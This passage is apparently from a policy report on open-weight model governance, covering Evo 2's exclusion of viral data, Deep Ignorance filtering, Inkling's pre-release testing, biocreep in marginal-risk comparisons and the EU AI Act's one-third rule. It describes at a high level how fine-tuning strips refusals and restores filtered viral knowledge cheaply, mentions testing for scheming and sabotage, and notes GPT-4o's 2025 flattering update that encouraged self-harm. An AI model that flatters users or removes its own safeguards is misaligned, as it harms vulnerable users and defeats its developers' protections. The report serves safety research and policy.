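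A host is also a private company with little outside accountability. Hugging Face's terms let it remove content at its sole discretion, according to ConductAtlas, and complaints about a decision go back to the company that made it. Users in the European Union may have stronger rights, because the Digital Services Act sets moderation procedures for the platforms it covers. Elsewhere, a researcher may never learn why a host removed their model. The different treatment of Xi and Biden suggests how a host with wider powers might act under pressure from governments or advertisers. Hosts also have a reason to be lenient, because a large collection attracts users.

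These are good reasons not to make hosts the general judges of what people may publish. They are weaker objections to briefly delaying an upload when the uploader asks for advice or the model's origins look worrying, especially if the host gives its reasons and someone outside the company can hear an appeal. Most uploads would go through as they do now. The main drawback is that models from legitimate researchers who work with toxic data or study safeguards would often look suspicious and be delayed.

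Even a conscientious host would recognise some dangers much more easily than others. A moderator can tell what a model is for if its file name contains an actress's name and an obscene word, but would probably learn nothing from the name of a model trained on viral DNA. Few of that model's users would think to report it. The people who chose the training data are the most likely to understand the risk, and they can still leave some of it out.

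## Evo 2 and self-imposed limits on a biology model

Evo 2 is a model of DNA trained by the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Palo Alto. The institute left out the most worrying training data, the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. No law required the omission. In February 2025 the institute put the weights, the code and the remaining training data online, and outside researchers have since had some success in reversing the omission by fine-tuning the model.

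### A language model for DNA

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Organisms with badly damaged genes tend to die out, so a sequence that the model gives a low probability often doesn't work. Researchers can judge a mutation by comparing the model's probabilities for a gene with and without it. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that Evo 2 was over 90 percent accurate at distinguishing harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. The model can also write new DNA as long as the genome of a simple bacterium.

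The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes. By the usual rule of thumb, training took about 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Arc used more than 2,000 Nvidia H100 processors for several months. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* estimates that a run of 10²⁴ operations costs in the high millions of dollars and that the largest biology runs use about a hundredth of the compute of frontier AI.

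Arc had Nvidia as a partner and collaborators at Stanford, Berkeley and UC San Francisco, so it was not short of hardware or talent. But like the smaller teams in the other cases, it could decide for itself what to release. A 2023 executive order had required companies to notify the federal government of biology models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and Evo 2 used about twenty times that many. The order never let the government block a release, however, and President Trump revoked it a month before Evo 2 was released.

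### What the makers removed and what they tested

Arc excluded every virus known to infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from Evo 2's training data. It kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. This rule is easier to apply than a list of dangerous viruses, and it also covers animal viruses that closely resemble human ones. But it removes many harmless viruses and some that vaccine researchers would like to study.

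Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and members of her lab advised the Evo 2 team on responsible development and release. She is also a co-author of the paper, so this was expert advice from inside the project, not outside review.

The team then checked whether excluding the viruses had worked. Evo 2 predicted their sequences poorly, and *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on how to govern such models, notes that the model's predictions about human viruses also got worse. When the team prompted Evo 2 to write genomes for the excluded viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. Few developers of biology models do this much. Epoch AI mentions Evo 2 as one of the few models, apart from the big language models, that had a risk assessment and safety tests before release.

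These tests support Arc's statement that the model would not give "productive answers" about such pathogens, but only if nobody alters the model, which is a large assumption when its weights are open. The team had no agreed standard for which tests to run, and adversarial fine-tuning would have been the most informative one.

Arc's leaders could have stopped the release. Nvidia could have withheld its processors, and the sites that distribute the weights could have refused to host them, but neither Nvidia nor the sites had a duty to look for dangers. An IRB would have had no reason to review the work because it involved no human subjects. *Nature* published the paper in 2026, about a year after the weights went online, so its referees could not have prevented the release.

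### Whether the exclusion survives fine-tuning

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned a smaller version of Evo 2 on viruses of the excluded kind and tested it on others left out of the training. They measured perplexity, which had also exposed the faults in Leahy's copy of GPT-2. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. The released model scored 3.83 on the test viruses, barely better than guessing, which suggests that the exclusion had worked. Fine-tuning lowered the score to 3.55. A control model fine-tuned only on bacteriophages scored 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant.

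A second test measured how well the models could predict which mutations would help a virus evade antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the released model did no better than chance and the fine-tuned one scored 0.59. Fine-tuning had restored a little of the missing ability, but anyone who wanted such predictions would have done better with an existing tool built for the task, which scored 0.8.

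Hernandez-Boussard, who advised Arc on the safeguard, is also a co-author of this study, which showed the safeguard's weakness. Helping to publish it is to the adviser's credit, but the study came nine months after the release. It used four processors and a small dataset, so Arc had the resources to run a similar study beforehand.

A larger collaboration including Scale AI and Princeton University reached a harsher verdict. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that after less than an hour of fine-tuning on one processor, the model predicted excluded viral sequences about as well as harmless ones. They also found that the released model already held some information about how mutations affect viruses, although its ordinary output did not reveal it. But they call Evo 2's abilities "too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponized today".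 Its predictions of mutations' effects had a correlation of only about 0.2 with laboratory results.

Neither study could show how good Evo 2 would have been with the excluded viruses in its training data, because nobody has trained that model. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained matched models with and without viral data, so they could compare the two directly. Their models work with proteins, the molecules that most genes encode, and come in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

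The filter worked better on larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predictions about viral mutations, but 99 percent as much on other proteins. Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even at the largest size. That cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much bigger models.

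The $80 is not an estimate for Evo 2, whose largest version has 13 times as many parameters and works on DNA. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, left out the cost of collecting the data, and measured predictive skill rather than the ability to cause harm. Still, an exclusion this cheap to reverse seems unlikely to stop a competent laboratory. It would stop someone who downloads the model but doesn't know how to train one, which may be all a developer should expect of it.

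The testers also had to decide what to publish. Black and colleagues left some details out of their methods and offered the code only on request, while Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, filtered data and fine-tuning code. Both teams thought other developers needed to know that the safeguard was weak, but tried not to give instructions for getting around it.

### *Deep Ignorance*

Filtering has held up better in language models. EleutherAI, the group that set out to copy GPT-3, worked with AISI on *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Casper's estimate that leaving material out works about ten times better than other defences is based on this study. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on all the text and others on a version without documents on dual-use biology.

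Reading every document carefully would have taken too many resources, so the researchers first searched for suspicious keywords, which flagged about 8 percent of the documents. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents. A less strict one used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last phase of training. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

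They measured the effect with multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless themselves but overlap with what an attacker would need to know. The filtered models did badly on these questions and resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

That is a big improvement on earlier defences, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost under $100 at current prices if the attacker already had a suitable dataset and knew how to use it. Those conditions may matter more than the money. Viral sequences are available in public databases in a form a biology model can use directly, whereas someone attacking a language model has to find and prepare hundreds of millions of words on the right subjects.

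O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that a filtered model, though it lacks the dangerous knowledge, can still use it if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. Combining the filter with other defences helped, but nothing they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such lookups. Their models were also small and deliberately basic, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to today's leading open-weight models.

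Only a team that trains a model from scratch can filter its pretraining data. A student who fine-tunes someone else's model inherits the effects of whatever data its developer left in. EleutherAI and AISI published their filter and their models, so other small teams can start from a filtered model, but a team has to know and care about the difference to choose one.

### How many biology models have safeguards

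Epoch AI looked for safeguards in 1,196 biology models from September 2024 onward and found at least one documented in 3.2 percent of them. The total includes general language models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, because scientists use them for biology, and 95 percent of those had safeguards. Only 1.4 percent of the other models, or about 17, had safeguards, and only about six of those had filtered their training data. An earlier survey of 375 biology tools also found safeguards in 3 percent.

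The true figures may be slightly higher. Epoch AI used a language model to search the papers for safeguards, and staff then checked each one it found. This removed false positives but would not reveal safeguards the model missed. Some developers may also have taken precautions without writing about them.

Nearly half of the models design proteins or small drug-like molecules, and many of them probably need no safeguard, so a low percentage with safeguards is not alarming in itself. It is more troubling that only 2.5 percent of all the models had a documented risk assessment, which means most developers of biology models have not shown that their models are harmless. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* continues earlier work with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, on ranking such tools by how dangerous they could be. This kind of ranking could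 help funders and hosts decide which models to examine.

Universities produce the vast majority of these models, and about one in five is a fine-tuned version of an existing one. The most popular starting point is ESM-2, a family of protein models without a viral filter. Arc's decision doesn't affect the 58 surveyed models that build on ESM-2.

### What American policy covers

Dual-use research has good aims but could also help someone cause serious harm. US policy on it was written for laboratories. In May 2024 the government published rules under which federally funded institutions would review certain work on dangerous pathogens in advance. The rules only recommended oversight of computational models. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) describes an April 2025 workshop on this problem. According to the National Academies, such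 policies did little to help anyone judge the risks and benefits of computational studies.

On May 5, 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments on pathogens and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. They took more than a year to produce the replacement, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, 2026.

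The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work that makes a biological agent more harmful, for instance by helping it spread or resist vaccines, and that could have serious consequences for society. If a project might come close to this, a committee at the researchers' institution assesses it, and an independent government board then makes a recommendation to the funding agency. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and up to five years of future ones. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees, so the system is still incomplete as of December 2026.

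The policy largely does not cover AI models. It does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even if the researchers use their software to design new biological agents, unless the project involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. It applies once someone proposes to make or modify a dangerous agent based on such a design. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with the outright ban on funding for dangerous laboratory work.

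| Source of money | Laboratory work that makes a pathogen more dangerous | Training or releasing a biology model |
|---|---|---|
| Federal grant | Banned; borderline projects need independent review | Not prohibited, unless a listed party is involved |
| Private money, at an institution with federal life-science grants | Institution must look for such work and report it every year | Not prohibited, unless a listed party is involved |
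| Private money, at an institution with no federal grants | Government "strongly" encourages equivalent oversight | No requirement |

Arc's university partners all receive federal life-science grants, so they have to check privately funded projects too. The policy counts bioinformatics as life-science research, so a university might have to check a project like Evo 2. But the banned category covers only research "with a biological agent", and training a model involves no agent, so the check would probably end there.

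A privately funded startup with no federal grants has even less to consider. Ignoring the government's advice may make it harder to get federal money later. According to the policy, stopping dangerous research by everyone would take new legislation, and a group of agencies will explore the options for privately funded work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November, finds no general federal law on biosafety and biosecurity. The only rules with enforceable legal penalties cover a list of particular pathogens and toxins.

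The Center for Health Security (2025), a research group at Johns Hopkins University, had asked Congress to extend dual-use oversight to computational research and the private sector. It also wanted the government to decide whether some biological datasets should be available only to approved users. Maiwald and colleagues' results give the second idea some support, since their models needed data on a family of viruses to become good at predicting it. Such controls would be most useful for unpublished data, because public sequences are as hard to withdraw as public model weights.

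Another possible checkpoint is the point at which DNA is made. A genome on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes the DNA, usually by ordering it from a company. A policy of November 5, 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the sequence. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend the system to other buyers. Suppliers can screen orders without knowing which model produced a design or whether its safeguards were intact. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the government's standards institute has warned that current screening tools might miss new sequences designed by AI.

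### Are the models dangerous enough to restrict?

Some researchers think the danger is too speculative to justify much restriction. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the evidence and found it immature, with weak methods and much guesswork. Writing a plausible genome is also much easier than writing one that works. *From prompts to genomes* explains that a virus must copy itself, package its genome and suit its host, and that a sequence can look natural without doing any of this. Someone has to build and test each design, which takes skill, money and a laboratory. If a specialised tool already predicts immune escape better than a fine-tuned Evo 2, releasing Evo 2 adds little risk on that task.

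Part of this argument is out of date. Researchers have used Evo models to design complete bacteriophage genomes, and some of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*. These viruses attack *E. coli* bacteria, not people. Arc had left this kind of virus in the training data, and the models' success with it suggests that Arc had reason to worry about the kind it removed. The need for expertise may not last either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the largest AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents can already choose and operate some biological tools for their users, and may help people restore abilities that developers filtered out.

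A stronger objection is that a model trained without data on human viruses is less useful for designing vaccines. Black and colleagues acknowledge that this could matter most in an epidemic, when speed is important. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) argues that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, because these tools could do so much for vaccines, agriculture and precision medicine. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology made a similar argument about laboratory research in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. He said the country should invest in doing such work safely instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease.

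If an attacker can cheaply fine-tune Evo 2 on the excluded viruses, though, a vaccine laboratory can too, and it has better access to data and expertise. The exclusion therefore hinders medicine less than it first appears to, and also protects the public less.

A developer who wanted stronger protection could keep the full model for approved scientists and publish only a weaker version. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that would make this easier by confining the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model, which the developer can remove before release. A nonprofit that did this would have to decide which virologists to trust, or find someone else to decide.

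## Thinking Machines' Inkling and the norms for releasing open weights

Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco startup led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, relied mainly on testing when it released Inkling, a general-purpose model, in 2026. It published Inkling's weights on July 15 and those of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on July 30. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published the next day, explains how the company decided that both releases were safe enough. No law required the company to test the models this way, and few developers of open models have described a process as careful.

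Thinking Machines has far more money than most small teams. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, notes that the company trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took 6 × (4.1 × 10¹⁰) × (4.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about five times as many as for Evo 2. The company has its own safety staff and could arrange outside testing. Inkling's release therefore shows what a startup can do voluntarily when money is not the main obstacle.

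### What the company and its testers looked for

Thinking Machines' main question was whether the weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond what existing open-weight models allowed. It also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, and the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

The company's own tests covered three areas. The first was weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and hacking, where it tested what the model knew and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second was general misuse, including harmful actions the model might take when it has access to software tools. For the third, the company wrote harmful prompts in 17 languages, as text, images and audio, and paired them with harmless prompts that looked similar. The harmless prompts are useful because a model that refused everything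 would score perfectly on the harmful ones. In all three areas, both models did about as well as other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations had access to Inkling before its release. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tried to get the model to help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected when it was being tested. Handshake AI tested how the model responded to vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders. Scale AI looked for other ways to make the model break Thinking Machines' rules.

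In one sentence covering all four sets of results, Thinking Machines says the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond that of existing open models and, "where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models'. The company does not say how long the testers had, what they criticised or whether they were free to publish.

OpenAI disclosed more about the outside advice it received on gpt-oss. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's testing method and made recommendations, and the model's documentation listed which ones OpenAI had followed and why. But METR had to show OpenAI its account of the review before publishing it, and removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. METR says this did not change its conclusions.

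### Why refusals did not count

Inkling refuses many harmful requests, but Thinking Machines did not treat these refusals as a lasting safeguard because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at the university and FAR.AI could defeat the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

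Testers also can't tell whether a model that refuses a question about a pathogen could have answered it. Thinking Machines therefore fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open models, so the company concluded that removing the safeguards would not create a material new risk.

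*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI used a harsher form of adversarial fine-tuning on gpt-oss, trying to make the model as capable as possible at dangerous tasks. OpenAI trained one version on problems related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and another on hacking challenges. It then compared them with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which had received no such training. This advantage for gpt-oss made the test stricter.

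Thinking Machines says only that it trained its versions to comply. Its test is therefore good evidence of what Inkling already knew, but weaker evidence of what a determined user could teach it. This limitation matters because the company expects users to customize the model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that it is betting businesses want a model they can make their own. A malicious user could also further train an existing model of similar strength, so the omission doesn't refute the company's conclusion. But the company would need to show that Inkling is no easier to train for harm than the alternatives.

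Scores for refusing harmful requests can also mislead. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) includes results from FORTRESS, a benchmark of adversarial prompts. Inkling scored 78 percent, the best of the six open-weight models listed, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 71 percent. But The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in SaferAI's evaluation. The two evaluations used different prompts, and a reader who saw only the FORTRESS scores would think that GLM-5.2 had fairly good safeguards.

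### Who made the decision

Thinking Machines chose the testers and the models for comparison, decided what counted as a "material" risk without giving a numerical threshold, and made the final decision to release. Its account does not mention any outsider with a veto. The four testing organisations could advise, and Hugging Face could have refused to host the files. The US government's voluntary programme for reviewing models before release apparently leaves out open-weight models, including those from startups, according to Tech Policy Press.

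Willison wrote on July 16 that Thinking Machines would release Inkling-Small's weights only once it had finished testing the model, and nothing suggests that the company ignored a warning. But he found Inkling's documentation much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. It says that the company "applied mitigations" before release but not what they were, so an outsider can't judge whether the company's conclusion was right.

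Thinking Machines acknowledges that its framework is not yet a complete standard. It has yet to settle what evidence should justify wider access, how to treat uncertainty and what should make it pause, and it plans to publish criteria for these decisions. It cannot apply them retroactively to Inkling, because an unaffiliated user has already put a mirror of the model on Hugging Face. The developer of a closed model can still reverse a release. Casper and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version after outsiders reported the problem.

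### How other open-weight releases compare

Most developers of open models do much less. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They propose four requirements for what they call "proportional evaluation". They also reviewed the evaluation practices for 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four requirements, and most met none. Inkling came out too late to be included.

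The result fits earlier findings. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that the leading developers of open-weight models rigorously evaluated their models' safety, though developers may run tests without publishing them. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models similar to gpt-oss within weeks of it but presented no comparable evaluations. Both may have had good reasons to think their models safe, but the public could not check those reasons.

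Without a shared standard, one company's caution may also have little effect on what becomes available. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares two models from May 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping someone make weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined set of general benchmarks. These benchmarks don't measure the danger Anthropic warned about, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody had to establish that before DeepSeek released it.

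### The "no worse than existing models" test

Thinking Machines and OpenAI both asked how much risk their models would add to what was already available. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, also used this approach in its 2024 report on open-weight models. It is a sensible place to start because if an attacker can already download an equally useful model, withholding another one protects almost nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of its benefits. It is also much easier to give two models the same test than to predict how many attacks one of them will cause.

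The published scores support Thinking Machines' case. GLM-5.2 beat Inkling on most of the benchmarks in its documentation and scored 83 percent to Inkling's 64 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, so a hacker would probably have chosen GLM-5.2 anyway. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives Inkling-Small the same overall score as DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model of almost the same size.

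The weakness that Özcan and colleagues identified, a baseline that moves with each release, gets worse when the tests are imprecise. Suppose developers measure danger with 100 hacking tasks, and the best existing open model completes 20 of them. A new model completes 30. If each developer compares the two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is roughly

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 100]

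which comes to 12 tasks. The increase of 10 is within that margin, so the developer can truthfully report no statistically significant difference. The next developer then uses the new model for comparison.

| Model | Tasks completed | Increase over previous model | Margin of error | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 20 | | | |
| First release | 30 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Second release | 40 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
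| Third release | 50 | 10 | 14 | 30 |
| Fourth release | 60 | 10 | 14 | 40 |

All four releases pass, but the success rate triples. Testing on more tasks would make the measurement more precise, but a series of small increases could still pass if developers considered each one immaterial. Medical statisticians call a similar problem "biocreep". If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one, a series of approvals can end with a drug that hardly works. They usually address this by comparing each new drug with the best established treatment.

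Developers of open models could likewise compare each release with a fixed set of older models, or set an absolute limit. OpenAI did something like setting an absolute limit, since its safety framework also defines a "High" capability level that does not depend on what competitors have released. The objection is that a limit only restrains developers who accept it. Once another developer has released a model above the limit, a careful company that withholds its own may give up the benefits of release without making anyone safer.

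A team can reasonably use the marginal test, but the test may not establish when the whole field should stop, so somebody has to keep track of the total risk. Epoch AI reported GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox in October 2026, three months after Inkling's release. A developer that now compares its model with the best open ones has a more dangerous baseline than Thinking Machines had in July, although nobody decided that this increase was acceptable.

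A comparison of abilities can also miss how easy a model is to use. Inkling-Small does about as well as Inkling overall, but its compressed version can run on two Nvidia H200 processors, while Inkling's needs eight. Thinking Machines judged that neither model meaningfully broadened access, which was probably right because DeepSeek V4 Flash was already available. But a series of models, each slightly smaller and cheaper than the last, could give many more people access to the same dangerous ability without raising the highest score on any test.

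### What researchers don't yet know how to do

Even a developer that wanted to do everything right would lack some of the necessary tools. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, from choosing training data to tracking models after release. Filtering training data, as Arc did for Evo 2, works better for some dangers than others. Removing a whole scientific field seems to produce more durable safeguards than removing a narrow topic or a tendency such as toxic language. Filtering out hacking knowledge is harder still because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. OpenAI also tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Developers seldom say how much data they removed, so other researchers can't easily tell why some filters work and others don't.

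Training a finished model to resist tampering is even less reliable. Casper and colleagues observed that the developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, far more than other researchers find when they attack the same defences. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to researchers using different attacks and different measures of success. It offers a common set of tests, which should make exaggerated claims easier to catch but does not itself make models harder to alter.

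Thinking Machines found that Inkling occasionally complies with harmful requests if the user phrases them indirectly or as role-play. The company advises businesses to add a separate filter, such as Llama Guard, to check the model's inputs and outputs. Someone who runs the model at home can leave the filter off. The UK AI Security Institute still considers such filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and they save honest developers from building their own.

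Small teams can also cause damage by accident. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. Standard evaluations often fail to detect this, according to Özcan and colleagues. A startup that fine-tunes Inkling on its customer-service records could therefore publish a model that is more likely to help with crimes, and would have no particular reason to check.

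### Releasing a model in tiers

Özcan and colleagues want the degree of access to a model to depend on the evidence that it is safe. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute would develop the tests and risk thresholds with experts in fields like chemical weapons. Most models could stay freely available. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could limit downloads to verified researchers, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with patient data. Other researchers could run experiments on it in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any of these kinds of access.

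Thinking Machines describes a similar progression. A company could first give selected security experts access to the model on its servers, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. It could then open the service to the public while monitoring use, let customers fine-tune the model without downloading it, and release the weights only if the evidence supports it. Thinking Machines argues that fine-tuning on the company's servers gives customers most of the benefits of openness. It has a commercial interest in this stage because it sells such a service, Tinker.

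In its account, Thinking Machines mentions no period of limited public access before it released Inkling's weights. This fits its rule of choosing the most open option that the evidence supports, since it had concluded that Inkling added no material risk. On this account, though, Inkling is a better example of testing before release than of tiered release.

Tiers also raise a timing problem. According to research on staged release that NTIA quotes, substantial studies of a model's social effects can take weeks, months or even years. But Thinking Machines warns that the stages must move quickly because AI improves so fast. If a competitor is likely to release an equally capable open model within a few months, a year of limited access would mostly delay the careful company's own users. A few weeks might still help defenders fix software, since they often know what to do once someone has found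 the flaw.

A small team would struggle to run such a system alone, because it involves checking applicants' identities, monitoring use and keeping servers running. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that this takes continuing investment. A student could use Hugging Face's option to approve each download, but would have to judge strangers' applications with little help. It would be more practical for a university or public institute to vet researchers once and for many small developers to rely on its decision.

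### What testing would cost a small team

There is no standard price for testing an open-weight model properly, but hardware costs give a rough idea. The costs in the table are based on renting H200 processors at an assumed $3 an hour each and using them continuously for a week. The processor counts for the Inkling models come from the company's documentation, while the count of one for the small model in the first row is an assumption.

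| Model | Processors needed to run it | Cost for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 1 | $504 |
| Inkling-Small, compressed | 2 | $1,008 |
| Inkling-Small, uncompressed | 8 | $4,032 |
| Inkling, uncompressed | 16 | $8,064 |

Fine-tuning the larger models would need more memory than running them, so adversarial fine-tuning would cost more than this. But hardware is probably not the main obstacle for a small model. Maiwald and colleagues needed less than $80 of computing to undo their filter. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* gives developers open-source software for testing a model with its safeguards removed.

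Expert labour costs much more. The two person-years of Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI would cost several hundred thousand dollars at ordinary technical salaries. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used four biology evaluations from SecureBio, an outside organisation specialising in biological risks. A hobbyist couldn't easily write such tests or interpret the results, and might not get access to the most sensitive questions.

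A team that fine-tunes someone else's model could remove the refusals from both the original model and its own version, run the same public tests on both, and publish the difference. This would be less work, taking a competent programmer perhaps a few days. It would show whether the team had made the model noticeably better at a dangerous task that the tests cover, but would miss dangers that nobody has written a test for. Small teams should also compare their versions with a fixed older model. Otherwise, each team could slightly improve on the previous version and report almost no change, even as the improvements add up.

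The amount of testing demanded of a team should depend on what it has changed. Making someone with a Welsh translation model hire a biologist would be pointless, but a startup that trains a model on unpublished virology data should probably hire one. RAND's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* notes that EU law already requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate to their aims, but treats the methods for doing this in AI evaluations as something researchers still have to develop.

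Thinking Machines advises anyone who builds on Inkling to test the safety of their own version before using it, but Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence does not require this. The company and its four outside testers tested the models it released in July. If a small team fine-tunes one of those models and uploads the result, those tests do not cover the new model.

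## The EU's one-third rule for people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act can make a small team legally responsible for a model it has adapted from someone else's, but generally only if the team used more than a third as much training compute as the original developer. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so almost everyone who adapts an existing model falls outside this part of the law, whatever they have taught the model to do.

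### Which models the Act covers

The Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The provider is the person or organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties if they offer the model in the EU, even free of charge. Uploading a model to a public site can count as placing it on the market, in which case the provider is the uploader, not the site.

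"A wide range of tasks" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as a guide. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. The Commission checked the figure against eight existing models. One with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² operations, because its developer trained it on relatively little text. Another with only 600 million parameters exceeded it, at 1.3 × 10²³, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

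The criterion has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess isn't general-purpose, however much compute went into it, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if its training compute was below the threshold. Evo 2 used about 20 times the threshold, but it generates DNA rather than language or pictures, so it probably falls outside these rules. Its developers were still worried enough about misuse to remove part of its training data.

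The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is among the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The rough estimate in the previous section puts Inkling slightly above the threshold. If the estimate is right, the Act required Thinking Machines to evaluate Inkling for systemic risks when it offered the model in the EU, although the Act did not prescribe the tests the company ran.

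### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not define how much someone must change a model to become its provider. In the Commission's view, downstream modifiers become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that this applies only to downstream modifiers. If the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model.

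Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Using the formula from the first section, which the Commission also gives, the training compute is

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If a small team then fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, it uses

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

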